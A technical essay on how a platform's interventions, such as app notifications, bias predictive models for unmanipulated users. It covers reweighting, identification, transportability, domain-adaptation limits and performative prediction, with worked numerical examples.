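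Reweighting looks more promising, because developers use it to correct for differences between two populations. They give each training record a weight equal to the frequency of its features in the target population divided by their frequency in the training data. If new users make up 50% of the training records but 80% of the people the model will serve, new users' records each get a weight of 1.6 and regular users' records get 0.4. Reweighting can help a model that is too simple to fit both groups well.

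Manipulation produces concept shift, which reweighting does not correct. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes reweighting as a common way to handle covariate shift. Reweighting gives everyone with features x the same weight, whether or not they received a notification, so the weighted average of their outcomes is still f0(x) + π(x)τ(x). *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) relies on the fact that such weights leave the average outcome at each x unchanged to create artificial covariate shifts.

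If the unmanipulated users have the same mix of features as the training users, every weight is 1 and the correction has no effect. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a similar failure in measuring a language model's uncertainty. Peer pressure changed the model's answers but not the questions, so the weighted and unweighted methods gave identical results.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can handle arbitrary changes in how outcomes depend on features, and that a model needs new information, such as fresh labelled examples. Here, the model would need outcomes from users who received no notifications, or at least a record of who received one.

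Developers can easily overlook the problem, and so can the AI systems that now write much of their code. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build risk models from records in which past decisions had affected the outcomes. The intended target was the risk without intervention. Without a hint, the six older models never produced suitable code for the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. The five newer models did so in 23% of their child-welfare responses and 2% of their healthcare responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the success rate was 99–100%. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not adequately address it.

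### When a new model replaces the old one

The error can occur even if a platform continues to manipulate some users. If the manipulation rate changes from π(x) to π′(x), a model trained under the old rate is off by [π(x) − π′(x)]τ(x). Replacing the predictive model can change this rate, because many platforms use predictions to decide whom to influence and how strongly.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, analyse this case. They assume that a person's outcome depends partly on the prediction about that person:

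y = g(x) + αŷ + noise

Here g(x) is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the prediction, and α is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. In the earlier lending example, α is positive because a higher predicted risk makes default more likely.

Suppose the platform collects training data while it is using a model f_old. The average outcome in those data is g(x) + αf_old(x), so this is what a newly trained model h learns to predict. The platform then starts using a different model, f_new, to make its decisions, and the average outcome becomes g(x) + αf_new(x). The predictions of h are now off by α[f_old(x) − f_new(x)]. With squared loss, the expected error of h was σ² before the change. Afterwards it is:

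σ² + α²d², where d² is the average of [f_old(x) − f_new(x)]²

The extra loss is therefore α²d². For example, suppose the app sends more notifications to users with higher predictions, so that each additional predicted visit causes half an actual visit. If the old model predicted 20 visits for a group and the new one predicts 12, average visits fall by 4 and the squared error of h rises by 0.5² × 8² = 16.

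Proposition 1 in the paper extends the result to other loss functions:

(μ/2)α²d² ≤ extra loss ≤ (γ/2)α²d²

μ and γ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss (its second derivative with respect to the outcome). Squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so μ and γ are both 2, and the bounds calculated from them both equal α²d². The published proof leaves out noise by setting the training error to zero. This makes no difference for squared loss, because noise adds σ² both before and after the change.

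The result assumes that the prediction's effect is linear, with the same α for everyone. It also assumes that the mix of features stays fixed, although notifications can change features such as recent visits. The problem must be realisable, meaning that the family of functions the developers search contains the correct one, g(x) + αf_old(x). Finally, each person's outcome can depend only on the prediction about that person, so the result does not cover users who influence their friends.

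Under these assumptions, the measured loss rises whenever predictions affect outcomes (α > 0) and the two models disagree (d > 0). There is no threshold like the manipulation rate of one half, because f_old gives everyone with features x the same prediction and therefore the same push. The old test data contain no mix of pushed and unpushed users with the same features, so the score cannot improve through the loss of such a mix. The extra loss disappears when retraining settles on a performatively stable model, because the two models then agree.

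Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also ran simulations based on census records. Even with about 200,000 training examples, an ordinary model's error after the change grew with α. Giving the model the old predictions as an extra input increased the error when those predictions were an exact linear function of the other features, but they also identify conditions under which this method recovers the effect.

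### A feature that predicts only because it triggers the manipulation

A harder case for the argument is a feature that predicts the outcome on the platform only because the platform acts on it. Suppose 20% of users leave an item in the basket, and the app notifies all of them and nobody else. Without notifications, both groups would open the app 10 times a week on average. The notifications add 8 visits a week, so a model that uses the basket feature learns to predict 18 visits for basket users and 10 for the rest.

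The model's test error is 4, the lowest possible. If the developers remove the basket feature to see whether it matters, the new model predicts 11.6 for everyone and the test error rises to 14.24, so they would naturally put the feature back. But on users without notifications, the average error is 16.8 with the feature and 6.56 without it.

The formula still gives the right answer. The manipulation rate is 1 for basket users and 0 for everyone else, so the average of (πτ)² is 0.2 × 64 = 12.8, which is the difference between 16.8 and 4. The example shows that a low overall manipulation rate is not reassuring. The app notifies only a fifth of its users, but the threshold of one half applies to the rate among users with the same features, which is 100% for basket users.

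This also shows how a larger model can get a better test score while its predictions for unmanipulated users get worse. With a constant effect and a fixed number of notifications, the average of (πτ)² is highest when the features reveal exactly who will receive one. A model with more features, or more ability to combine them, comes closer to this because it can better reconstruct the app's targeting rule.

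No one can detect the mistake from the records, because every basket user received a notification. These users might open the app 10 times without the notification, so that it adds 8 visits, or they might open it 18 times without the notification, so that it adds none. Both explanations fit the records equally well. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version of this point for predictions. If a fixed rule computes the predictions from the features, the data cannot separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the features without further assumptions.

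In medicine, a feature of this kind can even make a risk factor look protective. Schulam and Saria discuss a model from Caruana and colleagues (2015) that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The hospital had been admitting patients with asthma directly to intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide who could safely go home might have given patients with asthma less care.

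Removing suspicious features does not always work, because some, like past spending in the loyalty-programme experiment, predict both ordinary behaviour and the response to manipulation. *How causal machine learning can leverage marketing strategies* (2022) found the same pattern with a retailer's drugstore coupons. Suppose each extra dollar of past spending predicts 50 cents more spending now, plus another 20 cents if the customer gets a coupon. If 80% of customers get coupons, the model learns a slope of 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.20, or 66 cents per dollar. That is 16 cents too high for customers without coupons, but dropping past spending from the model would also remove the 50 cents that does apply to them.

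## When accuracy carries over to unmanipulated users

A well-trained model's predictions for unmanipulated users are off by π(x)τ(x), so they are right exactly when this product is zero for every kind of user the model will be used on. For each kind, either the platform did not intervene on those users while it collected the data (π(x) = 0), or its intervention did not change their average outcome (τ(x) = 0). Weaker conditions can be enough if the model only has to rank users correctly, if the platform will keep intervening in the same way, or if it kept good records of whom it influenced.

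### When the manipulation changes nothing

If a shopping app announces its new logo to half its users and nobody buys more or less as a result, τ(x) is zero, and the model learns f0(x) as it would have without the announcement. The effect has to be zero at every value of x, not just on average. Suppose a different message adds 4 visits a week among new users and removes 4 among regular users. With equal numbers of each, an experiment would find no average effect. But if a model is trained on users who all got the message, and its inputs include whether a user is new, it will predict 4 visits too many for new users who don't get the message and 4 too few for regular ones. A model without that input would still be right on average.

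A test score measured on manipulated users may not reflect a model's error on unmanipulated users, even when its predictions are correct for both. Suppose a notification leads half the users with the same features to make 4 more visits and the other half to make 4 fewer, regardless of their usual habits. The average stays the same, so the prediction is still correct, but the variance rises by 16. A model with an expected squared error of 4 on unmanipulated users would have an expected squared error of 20 on notified users.

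Even a large effect of manipulation does no harm if it changes the outcome only by changing the features. For example, a notification last week may have raised the count of recent visits, which the model uses to predict next week's purchases. If prompted visits lead to purchases as often as unprompted ones, the relation between visits and purchases stays the same and only the mix of features changes. The relation does change if people open the app just to clear the notification, because those visits lead to purchases less often.

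### When the same manipulation continues

A platform that forecasts demand for its own warehouse may not need predictions for unmanipulated users. The model has learned f0(x) + π(x)τ(x), so the platform only needs π(x)τ(x) to stay the same. If the app keeps sending the same notifications under the same rule, and people keep responding the same way, last month's accuracy is a fair guide to next month's.

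This condition can fail even if the app sends as many notifications as before. In the group that averages 10 visits without notifications and 18 with them, a model trained while the app notified 90% of users predicts 17.2 visits. If the novelty wears off and the effect shrinks from 8 visits to 3, the average falls to 12.7 and the prediction is 4.5 visits too high. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed in their Proposition 1 that a new predictive model can also break the condition if the platform uses it to decide whom to notify.

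### Ranking and calibration

A model trained on manipulated users can still rank unmanipulated users correctly, even if the probabilities it predicts for them are too high or too low. A correct ranking is enough to pick out the tenth of an app's users who are most likely to buy. Setting insurance premiums also requires calibration, meaning that the predicted probabilities match how often the events occur.

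Take three groups whose baselines are 2, 4 and 6 visits a week, and a model that learns their average outcomes under different kinds of manipulation:

| Manipulation during training | Predictions | Order | Levels for unmanipulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6 | Correct | Correct |
| Effect of 5 on every group, all users notified | 7, 9, 11 | Correct | All 5 too high |
| Effect of 6 on the lowest group only | 8, 4, 6 | Wrong | Lowest group 6 too high |
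| Effect of 5 on anyone notified, but only the lowest group notified | 7, 4, 6 | Wrong | Lowest group 5 too high |

The last row shows that the rate of manipulation has to be uniform as well as the effect, or at least that the product π(x)τ(x) has to be uniform. Platforms that target their notifications rarely meet this condition.

If manipulation has the same effect on everyone, subtracting that effect recovers users' unmanipulated levels. But developers need to learn the size of the effect from another source if everyone is notified, because records of 7, 9 and 11 fit baselines of 2, 4 and 6 with an effect of 5 as well as baselines of 7, 9 and 11 with no effect.

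A manipulation can affect groups unequally without changing their order. Two groups stay in the same order as long as the lower one does not gain more from the manipulation than the gap between their baselines. In the loyalty-programme experiment by Bies and colleagues, push messages raised spending most among people who already spent heavily. An effect that grows with the baseline widens the gaps between groups without reordering them, so a model trained on such data might still identify the biggest spenders but overestimate how much more they would spend than others without the messages.

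With yes-or-no outcomes, a message often can't change everyone's probability by the same number of percentage points, since a purchase probability of 98% can't rise to 103%. A message might instead double everyone's odds of buying, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 18% and one of 50% to about 67%. If the app notifies the same share of every group, the groups' purchase probabilities stay in the same order, but subtracting the same amount from each won't recover the probabilities for users who weren't notified.

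### When records of the manipulation are enough

A platform can also recover the baseline from data in which it manipulated many users, provided that:

- it recorded who received the intervention;
- some users with each value of x did not receive it, so that π(x) is below 1;
- among users with the same features, receiving it was unrelated to what they would have done without it.

When these requirements hold, E[y | B = 0, x] equals f0(x), so developers can fit a model to the unmanipulated users, or give the model B as an input and set it to 0 when predicting. An app that notifies a random 80% of the people with an abandoned basket, and logs each notification, meets these requirements. Holdout groups and propensity weighting also rely on them.

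An app that notifies everyone with an abandoned basket has no comparison group, however good its logs are. If it exempts one user in a thousand, the comparison group among 10,000 basket users is only about ten people. Even with complete logs and large groups, the comparison can mislead. Suppose a marketing manager exempts only customers who have phoned to complain, and x doesn't include the complaints. The exempted users might average 4 visits, when all basket users would have averaged 10 without notifications.

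### Whether data can settle the answer

These requirements are a case of identification, the question of whether unlimited records would be enough to determine a causal quantity. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines a causal quantity as identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution of observed data also give the same value for that quantity. The baseline of basket users whom the app always notifies is not identifiable, because the records would be the same whether the baseline is 10 visits and notifications add 8, or the baseline is 18 and notifications add none.

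If a model is deterministic, meaning that it gives everyone with features x the same prediction, the effect of its predictions cannot be determined from the recorded data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove this by constructing an alternative to the true explanation that ignores the recorded prediction and recomputes it from the features. The two explanations agree on every record and differ only when the platform deploys a different model.

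For example, suppose a user would make 10 visits without any influence, the app's model correctly predicts 10, and the notifications that follow add half a visit for each predicted visit. The user makes 15 visits. If the same arithmetic holds for everyone, at least three formulas fit the records:

- visits = baseline + 0.5 × prediction (the true one);
- visits = 1.5 × baseline;
- visits = 1.5 × prediction.

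Now the platform deploys a worse model that predicts 4 for this user. The true number of visits is 12, but the formula that uses only the baseline gives 15 and the one that uses only the prediction gives 6. Without notifications, the true number is 10, and the formulas give 15 and 0. This explains why adding the old predictions as an input increased the error in the census simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. The learning algorithm had learned the formula that uses only the prediction, which had a large error however weak the performative effect was.

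### Ways to separate a prediction from its effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which recorded predictions do reveal their own effect.

Accuracy carries over most dependably when the predictions are partly random. If the platform adds noise to each prediction before acting on it, users with the same features receive different predictions, and the platform can estimate the effect of the predictions by comparing those users' outcomes. Some systems already add noise to protect privacy. The result applies to a new model only if, for every combination of user features, the old system could have made the same prediction as the new model. Noise that moves predictions by at most 2 visits therefore supports conclusions about similar models, but not about switching notifications off. A lender using this method would also have to set interest rates partly at random, which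 Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently rules out.

Developers can work out a deterministic model's effect on outcomes if the model is more complex than the behaviour it predicts. Such a model is called overparameterised in this setting, although the word usually refers to a model with more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Suppose that outcomes follow y = 3x + 0.5ŷ and the deployed model predicts ŷ = x² + x. The records then follow y = 3.5x + 0.5x². If developers assume that users' own behaviour is a straight line in x, the x² term can only have come from the predictions, so its coefficient gives the predictions' effect, 0.5. Subtracting the predictions' contribution of 0.5x from 3.5x leaves 3x for users' own behaviour. If the deployed model had predicted ŷ = x, the records would have followed y = 3.5x, and developers could not have separated the predictions'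 effect from users' own behaviour.

The method's result can be wrong if its assumption about behaviour is false. If users naturally followed y = 3.5x + 0.5x² and predictions had no effect, the records would be identical and the method would still give an effect of 0.5. The developers cannot detect this error from the data, so they need some other reason to believe that ordinary behaviour is simpler than their model.

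Discrete predictions help because they jump while features change smoothly. If an app notifies everyone with a score above 50, users at 49.9 and 50.1 are nearly identical apart from the notification, so a jump in visits between them is a reasonable estimate of its effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. To apply the estimate to everyone, developers must assume that features and predictions contribute to the outcome separately, so that the notification would have the same effect at a score of 10 or 90. Without this assumption, the estimate holds only near the threshold, and the basket users of greatest interest may be far above it.

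Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three situations with the features of 195,665 Californians from 2018 census data and outcomes simulated from a known formula. They trained on data produced under one predictive model and tested on data produced under another, which they had fitted to randomly shuffled incomes to make its predictions very different. They created the situations by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the predictions, giving the deployed model squares and products of the features, or rounding its predictions to four values. In each case, a model trained on the old data with the old predictions as an input did as well on the new data as one trained on such data.

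In further tests, even a little noise was enough. In tests with small neural networks, the network that generated behaviour had three hidden units, and the old predictions became useful once the deployed model had more than three. With 5,000 training records, the error grew and became more variable as the new model's predictions differed more from the old ones. On two census tasks and a credit-scoring dataset, the method remained accurate even with a misspecified model until the old and new predictions were almost unrelated. When the predictions had a very weak effect, the method did slightly worse than ignoring them.

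These experiments used real features but simulated the response to predictions, so the results confirm the theory without showing that real users meet its conditions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using the method for small updates to a deployed model, not large ones. Predicting what users would do with no notifications at all usually goes well beyond a small update.

*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses events outside the platform as another source of variation. For example, a rise in the price of Bitcoin may lead people to watch more videos about cryptocurrency, and the platform then recommends more of them. Two such shocks in consecutive periods can identify the effect of recommendations even if the platform's algorithm is deterministic, while one shock is generally not enough. The earlier shock changes past recommendations, which influence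 current ones, and the later shock ensures that this past does not fully determine current viewing. The proof requires that the platform respond to the shocks and that the shocks could push consumption to any level. It also assumes that only the previous period matters directly and that past consumption and recommendations have separate, additive effects.

### Carrying results to another population

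A retailer might want to use a baseline learned in one country to predict purchases in another. Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal relation transportable from one population to a second if experiments and observations from the first, combined with observations from the second, are enough to determine the relation in the second.

In the main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York City, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution. Suppose instead that they measured language skills, not age. If the cities differ in skills only because New Yorkers learn the language younger, the average result from Los Angeles applies unchanged. If they differ in skills because they differ in age,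 the Los Angeles average may not apply. The researchers cannot tell from the data which case they are in, because both can produce the same distribution of everything they measured.

Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a causal diagram and mark each mechanism that might differ between the populations. They then use the do-calculus, a set of formal rules for manipulating expressions with the do-operator, to check whether the result carries over. A difference in who gets treated does not prevent this, because randomisation removes the influence of that choice. A platform's baseline f0(x) from an experiment in one country can therefore hold in another with a quite different manipulation rate, as long as people with the same features would behave alike without manipulation. The ordinary predictor E[y | x] can fail even then, because it depends on the manipulation rate.

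The procedure is complete for causal effects, meaning that if its rules cannot carry a result over, no method can do so without stronger assumptions. Its main requirement is that researchers already know where the populations might differ. A company learns nothing from the other country if it marks every mechanism as suspect, and gets a wrong answer if it leaves out a real difference. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) relaxes this requirement by allowing a few examples with outcomes from the target population. One of its algorithms needs no causal diagram. It builds candidate predictors from the source data and chooses among them by how well they perform on the target examples. The paper also sets out when source data speed up learning about the target and when they hinder it.

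### What similar features cannot guarantee

Domain adaptation is a related prediction problem, in which a learner has features and outcomes from a source population but only features from a target population, and must predict the target's outcomes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that might make this possible: the two populations have similar features, a single predictor in the family under consideration is accurate for both, and outcomes depend on features in the same way in both (covariate shift).

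Earlier work had shown that similar features and a shared accurate predictor are together enough for accuracy to carry over. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. For any learning algorithm and any sample size, there is a case that satisfies covariate shift and one of the two conditions, but in which the algorithm has at least an even chance of being wrong about at least half of the target population.

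In one example, the source cases are at odd positions along a line and all have outcome 0, while the target cases are at the even positions between them and all have outcome 1. The two populations are almost indistinguishable by the family of rules considered. The covariate shift assumption holds because no position occurs in both populations, so no position has conflicting outcomes. Yet a model that learns the source perfectly is wrong about nearly every target case. In another pair of examples, the learner receives the same data both times, but reweighting lowers the target error from 100% to 0 in one and raises it from 0 to 100% in the other.

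If an app manipulates users by sending notifications at random, the notified and unnotified users have the same distribution of features. The condition on features then holds perfectly, but no single predictor works for both groups. In the group with averages of 10 and 18, the best compromise, 14, is 4 away from both averages.

The theorems concern worst-case guarantees, so they do not imply that adaptation usually fails. Ben-David and colleagues leave open what a learner could do with other assumptions or with some outcomes from the target. Ben-David and Urner's later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows. Most of that data, however, can be target data without outcomes.

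Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) point out in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the standard condition on features is too strict. If the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog and yellow in every new one, the two sets are completely distinguishable, but we would still expect a classifier to work. The paper proves that a rule that fits the training data and uses only a few features will carry over to new data if the populations match on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use, even if everything else differs arbitrarily. The required number of examples grows roughly as (d + k log n)/ε, where k is the number of features a rule may use out of n, d measures how flexible the rules are, and ε is the permitted error.

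Suppose the app manipulates users by notifying all of them during training and none afterwards. If the notification doesn't affect behaviour, it is like the red pixel, and a simple model that ignores it can stay accurate. If it does affect behaviour, it is part of the true rule, and because the two populations differ on it completely, the theorem doesn't guarantee that accuracy carries over.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes "testable learning", in which an algorithm must either predict well or reject the target sample as too different. This is a useful safeguard when the features are unfamiliar, but a test based only on features gives no grounds for rejecting unmanipulated users whose features match the training data. *Rural Readiness* (2026) describes limiting the difference between source and target as still the dominant approach, and develops a framework for unseen targets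 without such limits.

### Robustness to many shifts

A model that stays accurate under many different interventions may have learned how those interventions work. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, for an agent that makes a decision, such as a prediction, and is told how its environment has changed. If the agent decides optimally after every change in a large class, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that influence its success.

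The proof reconstructs a causal model from the agent's decisions. It mixes two interventions in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's best decision switches. That switching point depends on the probabilities in the environment, so enough switching points reveal those probabilities and which variables cause which. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall while the shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt also show that, conversely, a good enough causal model is sufficient for deciding well after such changes. They checked the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

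One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor must judge the patients' risks without trial and error. To do this well across many wards and treatments, the doctor needs to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A model that had to predict users' behaviour under any combination of notifications, prices and rankings would similarly have to represent how these affect behaviour.

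The theorem requires much less of a model that faces only one change. To predict what users do without notifications, a model needs f0(x), which it can learn from unnotified users without representing any causes. Richens and Everitt assume robustness to changes in every variable of the environment, and expect robustness to fewer changes to require only partial causal knowledge. They also exclude decisions that affect the environment, such as a prediction that prompts a notification. The theorem therefore applies more directly to an outside forecaster watching the app's users than to the app itself.

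Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to sequences of decisions whose consequences pass through the environment, which is closer to a platform's position. Another 2025 result shows that agents that pursue many multi-step goals in one unchanging environment must have learned how it moves from one state to the next. The 2026 paper studies agents that are not told which environment they are in, so they must store any such knowledge in memory.

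### Effects that outlast the intervention

A habit can outlast the notifications that created it, but all the conditions so far treat a user as unmanipulated once the intervention is absent. Cheng and colleagues' model allows for lasting habits, because consumption in each period depends partly on consumption in the period before.

Suppose a user's weekly visits equal 5, plus half of last week's visits, plus 4 if the app sends notifications. Without notifications the user settles at 10 visits a week, and with them at 18. When the app stops sending them, the user makes 14 visits in the first week, then 12, 11 and 10.5. The immediate effect is 4 visits, but the accumulated effect is 8 and takes weeks to fade. Cheng and colleagues' method estimates the immediate effect, so subtracting it from 18 would give 14, not the baseline of 10.

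How much this matters depends on the model's features. A model that uses only age and type of phone, trained on notified users who have settled at 18 visits a week, will predict 18 for similar users. If the developers test it in the first week after turning notifications off, its predictions will be 4 visits too high. For people who never received notifications, they will be 8 too high, so the test reveals only half the error. If the model also used last week's visits, and had accurately learned how those visits and notifications affect this week's visits, it could predict correctly for both groups.

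These figures depend on the assumption that habits fade at a steady rate. Cheng and colleagues chose their model for its structure and do not measure how long platform effects last. They also assume that few influences date from before the previous period, apart from lasting habits that developers can include among the features. Some effects may hardly fade at all, and the feed experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues did not rule this out.

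A platform that has sent notifications to everyone for years may therefore have no data on how established users would behave without that history. It can withhold notifications from newcomers and observe their behaviour, but newcomers may differ from the people who joined years ago. To use the newcomers' outcomes as a baseline for established users, the platform would have to assume that the two groups would have behaved alike without notifications.

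## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

A platform that cannot find out how its users would behave without its influence might instead predict how they behave with it. This is difficult if the platform uses the predictions to decide how strongly to influence each user, because every correction to a prediction changes the behaviour again. Almost a century ago, economists began arguing about whether a forecast that affects its own outcome can ever be right.

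### Whether a published forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the modern research, he reasoned that people act on a forecast that has enough authority and reach, and their actions change the outcome. Forecasts of natural events don't have this problem. An economic forecaster could publish a corrected forecast that allows for the reaction, but people would react to that correction and to each further one.

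The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, and a long debate followed. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a false prediction can pass a test because people believed it, and a correct one can fail for the same reason.

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a study of election forecasts, answered Morgenstern mathematically in 1954. A forecast can help the leading candidate if voters like to back a winner, or hurt that candidate if they rally to the underdog. All three concluded that if the outcome has fixed limits and responds continuously to the published forecast, at least one forecast could be published and still come true.

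The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Let p be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the share the candidate gets after publication.

1. At p = 0, the gap R(p) − p cannot be negative, because no vote share is below 0.
2. At p = 1, the gap cannot be positive, because no vote share is above 1.
3. If R is continuous, so is the gap, and it cannot get from one end to the other without being zero somewhere.
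4. Where the gap is zero, R(p) = p, so the forecast comes true.

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers several quantities at once.

A forecaster may not find the right number by trial and error, even when the theorem guarantees that one exists. With a strong underdog effect, R(p) might equal 1 − p. A forecast of 30% then produces a result of 70%, and correcting the forecast to 70% produces a result of 30%. The corrections never settle, although a forecast of 50% would have come true. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) explains this in reply to Roger Buck, a critic who thought the theorem depended on a converging series of corrections.

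Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster needs to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, limited the existence result itself by showing that, in a model of markets under uncertainty, even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where forecasts tend to defeat themselves.

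Even a forecast that comes true may be a poor guide to what would have happened without it. Palacio-Vera shows that when people do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a fully believed public prediction can be correct even if no correct private prediction was possible. A forecast of a run can therefore come true for a bank that would otherwise have been safe.

### The distribution map

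*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning its first general theory of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. For example, saying "I apologize" performs an apology instead of describing one, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains.

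The forecasts of 1954 were single public numbers, whereas a machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person and may be wrong even if nobody reacts. Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes after the platform deploys that model. The distribution map, D, assigns a distribution to every possible model. In causal terms, D(θ) describes the data under an intervention that sets the model to θ. If nobody reacts to predictions, D(θ) is the same for every θ, and ordinary machine learning applies.

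Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from distribution D. There are then two ways to define a good model:

- A performatively stable model θ_S has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) of all models θ. On the data that its own deployment produces, no other model fits better.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)). Here each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce. This quantity is called the performative risk.

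The remaining condition, sensitivity, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The map is ε-sensitive if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is never more than ε times the distance between θ and θ′. Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance between distributions, which is how far, on average, probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

### Retraining from 10 to 20

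For a group of app users with the same features, the model predicts a single number of weekly visits, θ. Without the model, these users would average 10 visits a week. As in the earlier examples, each predicted visit causes half an actual one through notifications, so with the model they average 10 + 0.5θ.

The developers start with a model that predicts 10, which is correct for unmanipulated users. Once they deploy it, the average rises to 15. They retrain on the new data and get a model that predicts 15, which raises the average to 17.5, and so on.

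| Prediction | Average outcome after deployment | Error the platform sees | Error on unmanipulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 5 too low | None |
| 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 too low | 5 too high |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 too low | 7.5 too high |
| 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 too low | 8.75 too high |
| 20 (limit) | 20 | None | 10 too high |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

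ε < γ/β

The three symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. In the example it is 0.5, because raising the prediction by one visit moves every user's outcome by half a visit.
- γ measures how strongly convex the loss is, meaning the least it curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. For the squared loss (y − θ)², γ is 2.
- β measures how smooth the loss is. It limits how fast the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, can change when the data change. The slope of the squared loss is 2(θ − y), which changes by 2 for each unit of y, so β is also 2.

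The condition is therefore 0.5 < 1, which holds. It is sufficient because it ensures that retraining brings any two models closer together. The data that result from deploying each model differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. β limits how much that difference can change the slope of the loss, and γ limits how far the best-fitting model can then move. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below one, all starting points lead to the same stable model. In the example the factor is 0.5, so the distance from 20 halves each round and is below 0.01 after ten rounds.

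The predictions can converge whether notifications increase or reduce visits. If notifications annoyed people and the average were 10 − 0.5θ, the predictions would go from 10 to 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and approach 6.67. But if each predicted visit caused 1.2 additional visits, the predictions would go from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keep growing.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome jumps at a threshold. This would happen if an app offered a discount to everyone whose predicted chance of buying was below one half, and only people with the discount bought anything. If the model predicted 0 for everyone, they would all get the discount and buy, so the next model would predict 1. Nobody would then get a discount or buy anything, and the model after that would predict 0 again. No stable model exists, and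 the optimal prediction is one half, which is wrong by one half for everybody.

They also simulated loan applicants who change their features to get a better credit score. Retraining converged within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high. The applicants' chances of repaying did not change, so the simulation tests the theorem on gaming rather than on manipulated outcomes.

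### Stable models and unmanipulated users

The model that predicts 20 visits is stable, because 20 is the best prediction for users who average 20. If the variance of outcomes is σ² whatever the prediction, the model is also optimal, because the performative risk, σ² + (10 − 0.5θ)², is lowest at θ = 20. The platform sees no average error and has no reason to retrain, even though the model predicts 20 visits for people who would average 10 without it.

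Each retraining has made the model worse for these people. The first model was exactly right about them, but it scored worst on the platform's own data.

Stability gives no information about people the model never reached, because D(20) contains none of them. The same prediction would be stable if the baseline were 20 and the model had no effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing we hear challenges our beliefs.

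A platform that kept the results of earlier rounds can use them to estimate the average outcome for a prediction of zero. Predictions of 10 and 15 produced averages of 15 and 17.5, and a straight line through these two points gives 10 for a prediction of zero. But this estimate extrapolates well below any prediction the platform has tried, and assumes that nothing else changed between the rounds.

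### When the stable model is not the most accurate

Stable and optimal models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues illustrate with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic applies to purchases. In a hypothetical group, 60% of users buy if the app predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the purchase rate by 0.2 points. The stable prediction is 62.5%, because exactly 62.5% then buy. The optimal prediction is 66.7%, although only 63.3% then buy.

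The optimal model is less well calibrated but has a slightly lower expected squared error, 0.2333 against 0.2344. Its error is lower because it moves the purchase rate further from 50%, which makes purchases less random. A developer who minimised performative risk would therefore deliberately choose a prediction that is too high.

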